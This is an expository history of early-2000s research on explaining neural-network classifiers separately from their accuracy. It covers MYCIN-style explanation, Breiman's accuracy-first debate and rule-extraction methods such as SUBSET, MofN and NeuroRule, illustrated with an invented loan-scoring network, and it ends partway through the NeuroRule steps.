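# Explaining Neural Network Decisions as a Problem Separate from Accuracy: The Literature of the Early 2000s

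## Neural network classifiers around 2000 and why they were called black boxes

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small calculations, with adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets using examples. In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers used these networks largely for classification, which means assigning a case to one of a fixed list of classes. A network might classify a sonar echo as rock or metal, a patient as sick or healthy, or a loan applicant as a good or bad risk. The networks were often accurate, but a doctor or loan officer who wanted to know why a case had been put in one class could not find out by running the network again, because it would only return the same answer.

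Baron (1994) wrote in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* that networks appear as "black boxes", with no explanation of how a given output goes with a given input, and surveyed early attempts to solve this problem. People can see a black box's inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Over the next decade or so, a body of research treated this as a problem separate from accuracy, because it remained even when a network was right nearly every time.

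### How a network computes its answer

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin, describes the standard design. Input units hold the facts of a case as numbers. A yes/no fact becomes 1 or 0, a quantity such as age takes one unit, and an item with several possible values takes one unit for each value. Between the inputs and the output sits a layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a curved function, usually the sigmoid:

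sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives 0.5, a total of 4 gives 0.98 and a total of −4 gives 0.02. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, then, a hidden unit computes

h = sigmoid(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

and the output unit does the same thing to the hidden units' values:

y = sigmoid(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₖhₖ + c)

Users could read y as the probability of one of two classes, and they assigned a case to that class if y was above a chosen cut-off, say 0.5. Without a hidden layer, a network can separate the classes only by a straight boundary. Hidden units transform the inputs into new quantities, and the output unit then applies a straight boundary to those quantities.

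A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. The lender, the network and all the numbers are invented. The lender records three yes/no facts about each application: the loan runs over 12 months, the applicant has low savings, the applicant owns no property. Each fact has a weight of 4 into a single hidden unit with a bias of −6, so that

h = sigmoid(4x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ − 6)

and the probability of a bad loan is sigmoid(8h − 4). Since the three weights are equal, only the number of "yes" answers matters.

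| Inputs on | Total into hidden unit | h | 8h − 4 | Probability of a bad loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | −3.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.119 | −3.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | 3.98 | 0.98 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves an applicant with one adverse fact and refuses an applicant with two. A third adverse fact barely changes the network's output.

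### Training and testing

In practice nobody picked weights like these by hand. A developer collected past cases with known outcomes and ran backpropagation, the most widely used training algorithm of the period. It needs a cost, a single number for how far the network's outputs lie from the true classes. For one case with true class t (1 for a bad loan, 0 for a good one), a suitable cost is

−[t ln y + (1 − t) ln(1 − y)]

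The lender's network gives 0.05 to an applicant with one adverse fact. If that applicant repays, the cost is about 0.05. If the applicant defaults, it is about 3.1. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the cost. It starts at the output and carries the error back through the output weights to the hidden units, a process Craven describes as assigning blame. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, and the procedure repeats. The most popular version updates the weights after every case. Some developers added a penalty for complexity to the cost, but even then nothing in the procedure favours weights that a person can interpret.

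Accuracy is the share of new cases that a model classifies correctly. The cases must be new because a model can fit the peculiarities of its training cases so closely that it does badly on others, which is called over-fitting. Researchers therefore kept back a test set that the training procedure never used. Unless data were plentiful, they preferred k-fold cross-validation, in which they split the cases into k parts, trained on all but one, tested on the part left out, repeated this until every part had served once as the test set, and averaged the results. Many also set aside some of the training cases as a validation set to decide when to stop training. Craven insists that the test set must play no part in such choices, because the accuracy estimate would otherwise be biased. These methods gave researchers a trustworthy estimate of how often a network was right, but did not explain why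 it had classified a case as it did.

### Small networks, before "deep"

These networks were tiny by later standards. Most had one hidden layer and a few dozen inputs. The networks Craven trained to diagnose heart disease averaged about 37 units of all kinds and 267 adjustable parameters (weights and biases). His largest models, ensembles that pooled several networks, averaged 942 units and 10,839 parameters. A network for predicting the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, which Craven borrowed from other researchers, had 69 inputs and one layer of 15 hidden units. Baron describes a sonar classifier with just three hidden units. Some networks had more hidden layers, including an early one in Baron's survey that stored family relationships and had three. By comparison, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous in 2012 had 60 million parameters, according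 to *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025).

The word "deep" mostly belongs to that later period, and writers who used "neural network" in 2000 nearly always meant a shallow one. Accounts of the term's origin differ. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) dates the expression "deep learning" to around 2006, but traces networks with many non-linear layers back to at least 1965. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) credits Rina Dechter with bringing the term into machine learning in 1986 and Igor Aizenberg with applying it to neural networks in 2000. Both are probably right, in that a few people used the expression early and it became common only after 2006. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) dates Geoffrey Hinton's method of training networks layer by layer, and the start of the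 current period, to that same year.

### Two rivals that people could read

Researchers usually compared networks with two other kinds of classifier. One was the decision tree, which sorts a case by a series of tests. In Craven's made-up tree for heart disease, the top node sends a patient down one of three branches, depending on whether the resting electrocardiogram is normal, is abnormal or shows hypertrophy. A node below it tests whether cholesterol exceeds 200. Each path ends in a leaf labeled "disease" or "okay". To explain a classification, one reads off the tests along the path.

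The most common program for growing such trees was C4.5, which Ross Quinlan published in 1993. At each node C4.5 picks the test that most reduces uncertainty about the class. It measures the uncertainty of a group of cases S, in which a share pⱼ belongs to class j, as

info(S) = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

A group split evenly between two classes scores 1, and a group all of one class scores 0. The gain from a test is info(S) minus the average info of the resulting subgroups, weighted by size. By default, C4.5 uses a slight variant of this measure. The program splits until further splitting is pointless, then prunes branches that appear to overfit. Across six classification problems, Craven's pruned C4.5 trees averaged between 7 and 153 internal nodes, each of which is a test. Most people would find a tree with 153 tests hard to read, but each test still concerned something a user could name.

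Logistic regression, the other rival, is what remains of the network when the hidden layer goes:

y = sigmoid(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Rearranging this gives ln(y / (1 − y)) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so each weight has a fixed meaning. If "low savings" has a weight of 0.7, then low savings roughly doubles the odds of a bad loan, whatever else is true of the applicant. *Logistic regression and artificial neural network classification models* (2002) names these two methods as the models of choice in many medical classification tasks. *Comparison of artificial neural network and logistic regression models*, a 2005 study of head-injury patients, counted 45,646 publications on logistic regression in the PubMed index and 8,015 on neural networks. It suggested that regression was popular because it was easy to use and people could interpret its parameters.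 However, regression handles complex interactions between inputs poorly.

Neural networks predicted more accurately than C4.5 on all six of Craven's problems, by margins that ran from 2.5 percentage points on congressional voting records (92.2% against 89.7%) to nearly 10 on heart disease (84.5% against 74.6%). Those figures overstate the networks' general advantage, because Craven chose problems where networks did better and explaining them would therefore be useful. The advantage mostly disappears when networks are compared with regression on medical data. *Comparison of artificial neural networks with other statistical approaches* (2001) reviewed published comparisons, and in the eight largest, each with more than 5,000 cases, the two methods tied seven times and regression did better once. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues,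 2019) reached a similar conclusion about machine learning more broadly in clinical prediction. The black box was therefore a real dilemma only on some problems, since a user who wanted to understand the model could simply use regression where it predicted as well.

### What exactly was opaque

Neural networks were called black boxes because no single weight in a trained network had a meaning that the network's owner could state. The owner could still print every weight, and anyone with a calculator could use the weights to reproduce the network's output.

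The lender's network shows why, even with one hidden unit. The weight on low savings is 4. In a logistic regression, low savings would therefore add 4 to the log-odds of a bad loan. In the network, the log-odds are 8h − 4 (the fourth column of the table), and low savings adds 0.93 for an applicant with either no other adverse facts or two, but 6.09 for an applicant with one. This multiplies the odds of a bad loan by about 2.5 in the first two cases and about 440 in the third. Calculating these effects requires the bias, the output weight and the rest of the application, as well as the weight on low savings.

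In *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (1997), Craven and Shavlik grant that a single parameter is usually not hard to understand. But a typical network has hundreds or thousands of parameters, and the effect of one input may depend on the values of others. The effect may even change direction, because an input can push one hidden unit up and another down, and so raise the risk for some applicants and lower it for others. Craven and Shavlik say that people who analysed large databases for insight rarely used neural networks, mainly because training was slow and nobody could understand the resulting models.

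KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) questions whether neural networks are uninterpretable in any way that logistic regression is not. The challenge is fair as far as the number of parameters goes, since a regression with a thousand coefficients is also hard to read. But however large the regression, each coefficient adds the same amount to the log-odds per unit of its input in every case, whereas the effect of a weight into a hidden unit can vary from case to case.

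Craven explains that a network's hidden units often don't each stand for a recognisable idea. If they did, a user could learn the ideas and then follow the sum. Instead, networks tend to form distributed representations, in which a feature that an expert would recognise corresponds to a pattern across many hidden units, and each unit takes part in several such features. Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021), in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also cite distributed representations, along with parallel processing, to explain why these models are black boxes. Berkouk and colleagues link the phrase "black box" to the rise of deep learning, but Baron used it in 1994 for networks small enough to draw on a page, so the problem existed before larger networks made it worse.

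Researchers could sometimes work out what individual hidden units represented. Baron describes how David Rumelhart and colleagues examined the network that had learned the relationships within an English family and a matching Italian one. One hidden unit encoded a person's nationality, another the generation, and another the branch of the family. In a network that chose opening bids at bridge, four hidden units each specialised in one suit. Baron judged that such findings were specific to their problems and offered no general method. Researchers who wanted a general method mainly pursued two approaches, rule extraction and attribution. Rule extraction produces if-then rules or a decision tree that describes what a trained network does. Attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output.

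## Why accurate predictions were not thought enough

People wanted explanations of a classifier for several reasons, which writers of the period often did not distinguish. Suppose the invented lender refuses an applicant who has low savings and owns no property. From a description of how the network works, the lender's staff would learn that it refuses anyone with at least two of the three adverse facts. The applicant may instead want a justification, a reason why it is right to refuse people on those grounds. A loan officer who has to act on the network's advice needs convincing that the advice is sound. The lender's analysts may hope to learn something about borrowers, such as whether low savings matter only when combined with other problems.

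An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail another. The rule "at least two of three" describes this network perfectly, but it doesn't justify the refusal, and the analysts can learn something true about borrowers from it only if the network is right about them. An explanation might also convince the loan officer even if it is false.

### MYCIN's "why" and "how"

The demand for explanation came to neural networks from expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists. Researchers at Stanford built the best known, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. One of its rules was roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and spherical, there is strongly suggestive evidence, rated 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

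Explanation began in the MYCIN project as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by project members, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that an English translation would tell a doctor why the program was asking a question. In 1973 Gorry, a researcher at MIT, published an essay about a program for acute kidney failure. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought that experts could not use and improve such a program directly unless it explained its reasons in terms a physician could understand. The essay greatly influenced the MYCIN team, and over the next two years explanation became a major focus of their work.

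Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print a sample session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and can live with or without oxygen) and displays the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae family. A second WHY brings up the next goal, which is to identify the organism. When the doctor uses HOW to ask the basis for the finding that the organism is gram-negative, the program answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question. The program produced these answers from a stored tree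 of its goals and the rules it had tried for each one, moving up the tree for WHY and down it for HOW.

These answers described MYCIN's reasoning accurately, since they showed the rules the program actually ran, but they did not justify the rules. Clancey (1983) found this out when he tried to teach medical students with them, as he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule prevents MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug collects in developing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth, but nothing in the program contained that fact. MYCIN also could not explain why it asked about alcoholism before steroids, an order that might depend only on how the rules were numbered. Clancey found that physicians often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct either.

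Lenders had a similar problem before they had neural networks. Their scorecards gave an applicant points for each characteristic and added them up, so anyone could see how a score was reached. Yet Noel Capon, a marketing scholar, complained in 1982 that credit scoring relied on characteristics that merely correlated with repayment, and he wanted research into the ones that explained it. He objected that the points lacked a good justification, even though the calculation was transparent. Bart Baesens and colleagues later quoted his complaint in their work on neural networks for credit scoring.

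### What doctors said they wanted

The evidence that users cared about explanation came mainly from a survey. For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) collected questionnaires from 146 doctors. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were the 41% who responded from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians. The doctors rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

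| A consultation system should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physician users | 1.42 |
| be portable and flexible | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

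Explanation ranked first among the 15 items on the list, and the doctors agreed about it more closely than about any other. The ratings also varied little between specialties or between academics and private practitioners. Half of the course participants filled in the questionnaire again after the course. They demanded more overall but ranked the items in the same order of importance.

The questionnaire did not measure whether doctors valued explanation above accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe asked whether a system must *never* err, and a doctor who knows that colleagues err can sensibly answer no. None of their statements described a system that was right more often than a specialist but gave no reasons. They nevertheless conclude that physicians will reject a system that gives dogmatic advice, however accurate it is. This is a prediction about behaviour, but they had measured only opinions.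 They concede in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to doctors nationally, since nearly all of their respondents had academic ties, although they see no reason to expect very different results from a national survey. Their conclusion also calls for some caution because MYCIN could explain its advice and still never entered routine clinical use.

### Networks inherit the demand

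By then, people had come to expect explanations from medical software. *The Computer and Clinical Decision Support* (1990), an article for family doctors, describes explanatory power as a major attraction of the expert systems that dominated the field. MYCIN could answer the query WHY by translating the rule it was using. Neural networks could not do this because they had no rules to translate.

Machine learning researchers also had their own standard that required more than accurate predictions. Craven quotes Ryszard Michalski's 1983 "comprehensibility postulate", which holds that what a computer learns from examples should resemble what a human expert would write after studying the same examples. By this standard, a learned model should read like the rules that MYCIN's developers had obtained from specialists.

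Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, warned that networks might not realise their full potential without "some form of explanation capability". Scott and colleagues had used the same term for MYCIN's commands, and Andrews and colleagues cite a 1977 paper on MYCIN's rules as well as later work on explanation in expert systems. In AI as a whole, as Confalonieri and colleagues write, interest in explainability subsided along with expert systems after the mid-1980s, and recent successes in machine learning revived it. But a smaller group of researchers had extended the work on explanation to networks, and by 1995 they had produced enough methods to fill a survey.

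### Would better evidence of accuracy have been enough?

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) gives two reasons for wanting a comprehensible model. One is that designers and users must understand how a system reaches its decisions to be confident in its performance. This argument depends on the premises that people need confidence in a system before they rely on it and that only understanding can provide that confidence. The second premise looks too strong. Patients take medicines without being able to describe how they work, because trials have shown that they do. If users only want confidence in a network's overall performance, a bigger and better test should provide it.

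If a network is right 95% of the time, a doctor with a single patient still doesn't know whether that patient is one of the other 5%. A reliable probability for the individual case would help. But the doctor may also know something the network was never given, such as a recent operation, and can judge whether it changes the answer only by knowing what the answer was based on. The MYCIN project's history adds that doctors are morally and legally responsible for acting on advice, so they need to understand the basis for it. The same history lists understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion among the purposes of explanation. The last two call for caution, because an explanation can raise a user's confidence in a system without making the system more trustworthy.

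Another argument concerns errors that testing misses. Test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases. A network may rely on a pattern that holds in all of them but not next year or in another hospital, and its test score will then overstate how well it will do there. Someone who could read the model might spot the pattern. In principle, testing on later cases or cases from other places would be enough, but next year's cases don't exist yet when the developer has to decide whether to release the model. Reading the model is therefore most useful when conditions are likely to change or when errors are too harmful to wait for, a point that safety assessors later emphasised. The argument assumes that the reader knows the subject well enough to recognise a bad pattern.

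Craven and Shavlik's other reason is discovery. A network that predicts well has presumably picked up real regularities in the data. Some of them may be new to science, but people can examine them only if the model is in a form they can read. Evidence of accuracy cannot replace a readable model, since a test score of 94% does not show which features matter. Craven also suggests that a readable model could show developers how to encode their inputs better and so make the next model more accurate, though they would still need the test set to check whether they had succeeded.

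### Breiman's case for accuracy first

Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, thought his profession had its priorities reversed. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) distinguishes two cultures. Most statisticians assume that a simple formula, such as a logistic regression, generated the data, and then interpret its coefficients. Breiman estimates that about 2% treat that process as unknown and look for any algorithm that accurately predicts new cases. He belonged to this minority after 13 years as a consultant.

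Breiman argues that when statisticians interpret a model, their conclusions describe the model, and apply to nature only if the model behaves like nature. An inaccurate model that is easy to read will therefore easily mislead people. In his view, the most direct check is to test predictive accuracy, which means giving the model and nature the same inputs and comparing the outputs. He considers the usual alternatives, such as goodness-of-fit tests, weak. In his simulation with seven input variables, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the data were extremely curved.

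Readable models tend to be less accurate. Breiman called this the Occam dilemma and illustrated it with decision trees and his own random forests, which combine the votes of many partly randomised trees. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on each of ten data sets. Its error rate was much lower for recognising letters (3.4% against 12.4%) but only slightly lower for diagnosing diabetes (24.2% against 25.3%). Breiman's advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

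His best example concerns 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. The data contain 19 variables for each patient.

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all 19 variables | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 only | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression, variable 12 only | 15.7% |
| Random forest, all 19 variables | 12.3% |

The coefficients of the full regression suggested that variables 7 and 11 were the most important, but a regression on those two alone did worse than a rule that ignores all patient data. The forest ranked variables 12 and 17 highest. These two were highly correlated, and a regression on variable 12 alone did better than one on all 19 variables. Doctors who preferred the full regression because they could read it would therefore have been misled about which variables mattered. With 155 patients, the gap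 between the forest and the full regression is about eight people, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the failure of variables 7 and 11.

Breiman saw some value in understanding. He wrote that the goal was "not interpretability, but accurate information", and that people could get the information by probing a black box from outside. He was closer to the researchers who wanted to explain networks than his reputation suggests, because they too began with the most accurate model and tried to understand it afterwards.

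### The replies

The journal printed several replies with the article. David Cox, a statistician at Oxford, accepted that a black box might be best for short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings, where the future resembles the data, but said that people often want predictions for quite different conditions. For example, they might want to know how the number of cancers in the United States would change if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. Such a prediction can't be checked on a test set, because the data don't cover those conditions, and Cox thought that such predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed with him about these cases. This is a strong objection to relying on accuracy alone, but it does little to support explaining networks, since even a perfect account of what a network does would not show how cutting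 X-rays would affect the number of cancers.

Bradley Efron of Stanford objected that prediction is only occasionally enough. The post office needs only a method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but a medical researcher also wants to understand the disease. "The whole point of science is to open up black boxes", he wrote. He also doubted some of the evidence for the new methods, because researchers can easily cheat by accident, by choosing favourable examples or tuning the old method less carefully than the new one. Breiman replied that physicists accept equations that are very hard to interpret and extract what information they can from them. This is true, but physicists can derive new consequences from general relativity, which nobody could do with the weights of a network.

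*Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2020), a blog on causal inference, interprets Efron's and Cox's replies as calls for knowledge of causes. This interpretation fits Efron, who wrote that most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causal factors. Cox was more guarded and warned that a single type of study can rarely establish causes. Twenty years later, in *The Two Cultures*, Robert Kass still objected that Breiman had put prediction ahead of explanation and so mistaken one component of science for the whole.

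Bruce Hoadley worked for Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring company, and his reply questioned whether a model had to give up accuracy to be simple. His clients insisted on models they could interpret, and lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve a model before the company could use it. In his experience, meeting these demands reduced accuracy only a little. He had once built a large scorecard with 27 characteristics and 162 weights, and on the test sample it slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. He also had test samples from one, two and three years later, which are rare, and his scorecard beat a smaller conventional one on all of them. Hoadley had a commercial interest in scorecards and admitted that the result might not hold for other data. Still, it agrees with the medical comparisons in which regression did as well as networks, and suggests that the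 conflict between accuracy and simplicity is common but far from universal.

### Many accurate models, many stories

None of the replies resolved another problem Breiman raised, which is that many different models can be about equally accurate. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same events. If a statistician wants the best five predictors out of 30, there are about 140,000 combinations to choose from, and often many of them come within 1% of the best. Each contains a different set of "important" variables. Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights. He got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of the data. Hoadley thought the problem was even more serious, because he expected that for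 any black box in which some input is important, one could build an equally accurate one without that input.

This weakens the argument from discovery more than the others. An analyst who studies one of the 32 networks may learn a pattern that the other 31 don't share, and can't tell from the test scores which network to believe. Breiman's remedy was to combine many models, which reduces the instability. But the other networks hardly matter to a person who was refused credit, because only one network made the decision. A description of that network can be entirely correct even if it is a poor guide to why people fail to repay their loans.

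## Rules read from a network's weights and hidden units

The lender's network contains only weights and biases, so anyone who wants to describe it in rules has to derive them from those numbers. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces this line of work to Stephen Gallant of Northeastern University, who built what he called connectionist expert systems in the 1980s. "Connectionist" meant "based on neural networks."

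### Gallant's expert systems without rules

The most expensive part of building an expert system was getting the rules out of a specialist and debugging them. Gallant's *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (1987) describes MACIE, a program that avoided this step by using a trained network as its knowledge base. MACIE could still prompt the user for missing facts, draw conclusions and justify them with if-then rules, although its knowledge base held only a table of whole-number weights.

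Gallant's method, described in *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples*, a patent he applied for in 1985, depends on working out when the known facts are enough to determine the conclusion. It codes a true fact as +1, a false one as −1 and an unknown one as 0. The program adds the weighted known facts and the constant to get a total, K, then adds the absolute values of the weights on the unknown facts to get U. If the absolute value of K is greater than U, the unknown facts cannot change the sign of the total, so the conclusion is certain.

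In this coding, the lender's hidden unit has a weight of 2 on each fact and a constant of 0, which gives the same totals as before. Suppose the lender knows that an applicant has low savings and owns no property, but does not yet know the length of the loan. K is 4 and U is 2, so the network will predict a bad loan whatever the length. This gives the rule that if the applicant has low savings and owns no property, then the loan is bad. If the lender knows only about the savings, K is 2 and U is 4, so the program has to prompt for another fact.

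Gallant's test case was an imaginary factory that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons, with eight unreliable gauges and eight possible faults. The trained network diagnosed a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges looked normal, if the other readings fitted the pattern. An engineer writing rules by hand would probably link that fault to the two hydrogen gauges. The network scored about 810 points out of 1,000 on noisy examples, against 513 for always giving the most common answer.

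MYCIN explained itself by displaying a rule it had actually run, while MACIE derived a rule from the network's arithmetic. MACIE's rule could still be trusted as a description of the network, because the comparison of K and U guarantees that it holds. But the rule covers only the facts of one case, and it reads well only if the units between input and output have names. In the patent's made-up medical example, these units are named for fictional diseases such as "poblanocosis", and an expert can specify which symptoms each one depends on. Hidden units trained by backpropagation usually have no names, and later researchers wanted rules for the whole network.

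### How the 1995 survey sorted the methods

By the mid-1990s there were enough methods for Andrews and colleagues to propose a taxonomy, which most later surveys followed at least in part. According to *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), the taxonomy compares methods by the form of the rules, how much they use the network's internal structure, whether they need a special network or training procedure, the quality of the rules, and the computation required.

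Rules can take several forms, which the lender's network can illustrate:

| Form of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Propositional | If savings are low and the applicant owns no property, then bad loan |
| M-of-N | If at least 2 of the 3 adverse facts hold, then bad loan |
| Oblique | If 4x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ > 6, then bad loan |
| Fuzzy | If savings are low and the loan is long, then the risk is high |

In the fuzzy rule, "low" and "long" are matters of degree. The oblique rule is exact, but it only restates the hidden unit's arithmetic, so a loan officer would learn little from it.

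The best-known part of the taxonomy classifies methods by how much they use the network's internal structure. A decompositional method derives rules for each hidden and output unit, then combines them into rules relating inputs to outputs. A pedagogical method, such as Trepan, uses only the network's outputs for chosen inputs. Andrews and colleagues called mixtures of the two eclectic. Zhou notes that a 1998 revision added a category for methods that turn recurrent networks, which process sequences, into simple machines with a fixed number of states.

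Andrews and colleagues judged rules by four criteria. Accuracy is how well the rules' answers match the true classes, and fidelity is how well they match the network's answers. Researchers usually measured comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each. Consistency requires that rules extracted after different training runs classify new cases the same way. Breiman's experiment, in which 100 training runs gave 32 distinct networks, suggests that consistency may be hard to achieve even when a method describes each network perfectly.

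### Searching for sets of inputs

The simplest decompositional method treats every unit as a switch. The lender's hidden unit has a bias of −6, so it switches on when the weighted inputs add up to more than 6. A subset search looks for the smallest sets of inputs that switch the unit on whatever the other inputs are.

The search begins with single inputs. Each contributes 4, which is less than 6, so none is enough. Any two contribute 8, which gives three rules for the hidden unit:

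- If the loan runs over 12 months and savings are low, the unit is on.
- If the loan runs over 12 months and the applicant owns no property, the unit is on.
- If savings are low and the applicant owns no property, the unit is on.

All three inputs together contribute 12, but the program deletes the rule for them because any applicant it covers already falls under the other rules. The output unit has a weight of 8 from the hidden unit and a bias of −4, so it predicts a bad loan whenever the hidden unit is on. Replacing "the unit is on" with "bad loan" in the rules gives a complete description of how this network classifies applicants.

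Negative weights need a further step. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe a version, SUBSET, that first finds sets of positively weighted inputs that can switch the unit on. For each set, it then looks for the smallest sets of negatively weighted inputs that would switch the unit off again, and adds the condition that none of these is fully present. Inputs and hidden units in these networks never take values below zero, so a negative weight can only produce a "not" condition, which shortens the search.

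Even so, the search quickly becomes too long as inputs are added. A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets: 8 for the lender's three inputs, 1,048,576 for 20 inputs, and about 590 billion billion for the 69 inputs of the exchange-rate network that Craven studied. The list of rules can also be enormous, so a faster computer would not solve the whole problem. If a unit has 20 equally weighted inputs and needs any ten of them, each of the 184,756 possible sets of ten is a separate rule.

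Researchers therefore limited the search. Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano, who published one of the first subset methods in 1988, capped the number of conditions in a rule. They also considered only conditions that occurred in the training set, according to Duch in *Understanding the data*. LiMin Fu's KT algorithm restricted the depth of the search and used the weights to narrow it. Towell and Shavlik thought a fixed cap on conditions was risky, since some problems need long rules. For one of their own problems, even the smallest safe cap could have required examining more than 100,000 sets. They capped the number of rules instead and got about 300 for each of two problems from molecular biology. Many hand-built expert systems had more rules than that, but matching the network more closely would have required many more than 300.

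### Counting conditions instead of listing combinations

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists often contained a simple pattern. In one of their examples, a unit has equal positive weights from B, C and D and a negative weight of the same size from E. SUBSET returns four rules for this unit, which they could replace with the single rule that the unit is on if at least three of B, C, D and not-E are true. This M-of-N form also covers "and" rules, where M equals N, and "or" rules, where M is 1. It reduces the 184,756 rules for the 20-input unit to one, "at least 10 of 20".

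Their method for finding such rules, MofN, treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable. Suppose the lender had trained its network on two more facts, whether the applicant has a telephone and whether the application arrived on a Monday. Training rarely produces exactly equal weights, so let the weights be 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 for the three adverse facts, 0.2 for the telephone and 0.1 for Monday, with the bias still at −6.

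1. **Group similar weights.** The program repeatedly merges the two closest groups, stopping when no two are within 0.25 of each other. Here it ends with one group of three and one group of two.
2. **Average each group.** The adverse facts now all have a weight of 4.0, and the telephone and Monday both have 0.15.
3. **Drop groups that make no difference.** The adverse facts can contribute 0, 4, 8 or 12. The telephone and Monday add at most 0.3, which can never carry the total past 6, so the program removes them. It also removes any group that never affects whether the unit is on for a training example.
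4. **Retrain the biases.** The program freezes the weights and adjusts the biases by backpropagation, using a steeper sigmoid so that each unit behaves more like a switch. Suppose the bias stays at −6.
5. **Write a rule for each unit.** The unit is on if 4 times the number of adverse facts exceeds 6.
6. **Simplify.** Since one adverse fact is too few and two are enough, the arithmetic disappears and the rule becomes "at least 2 of 3".

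The biases need retraining because averaging can change what a unit does. For example, a unit with input weights of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 and a bias of −5.95 stays off when only the two weakest inputs are active, because their weights add up to 5.9. After averaging, every weight is 3.0, and any two inputs switch the unit on. A slightly lower bias would keep the unit off for the weakest pair, but also for the other two pairs, so retraining can only find the best compromise. The second test in step 3 is also risky, because a group that never mattered in the training examples may matter for a new applicant.

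Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on the two problems from molecular biology. On cases held back from training, the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks they came from, and more accurate than SUBSET's. They also did at least as well as rules from programs that revise a specialist's rules without a network. This last comparison is the most important for the case for networks, because it suggests that training a network gained something that the rules preserved. The comparison with SUBSET is weaker evidence, since Towell and Shavlik had programmed SUBSET themselves and called it a "straw man", although subset methods were the best published alternative. They also considered MofN's rules comprehensible to people.

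The networks in these experiments were also unusually easy to explain, because they had started out as rules. A program called KBANN translated a specialist's rough rules into a network with a unit for each concept. It gave heavy weights to the connections the specialist had specified and light weights to the others. Backpropagation then corrected the weights. After training, Towell and Shavlik could label each unit with its original concept, as long as training had not changed what the unit stood for. They found that these meanings were usually quite stable, though they cite earlier work suggesting this might not hold in general. They also say extracting rules from an arbitrary network is much harder. With no initial rules, MofN might produce "if at least 3 of these 7 inputs are on, then hidden unit 4 is on", and the user would still have to work out what hidden unit 4 meant.

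### NeuroRule

NeuroRule, which Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu published in 1996, started with an ordinary network and did not need a specialist's rules. It simplified the network until little remained to explain. Its final rules referred only to inputs and classes, so the hidden units did not need names. The lender's five-input network can again illustrate the six steps.

1. **Train the network.** The cost includes a penalty on weights, so that training pushes unnecessary weights towards zero.
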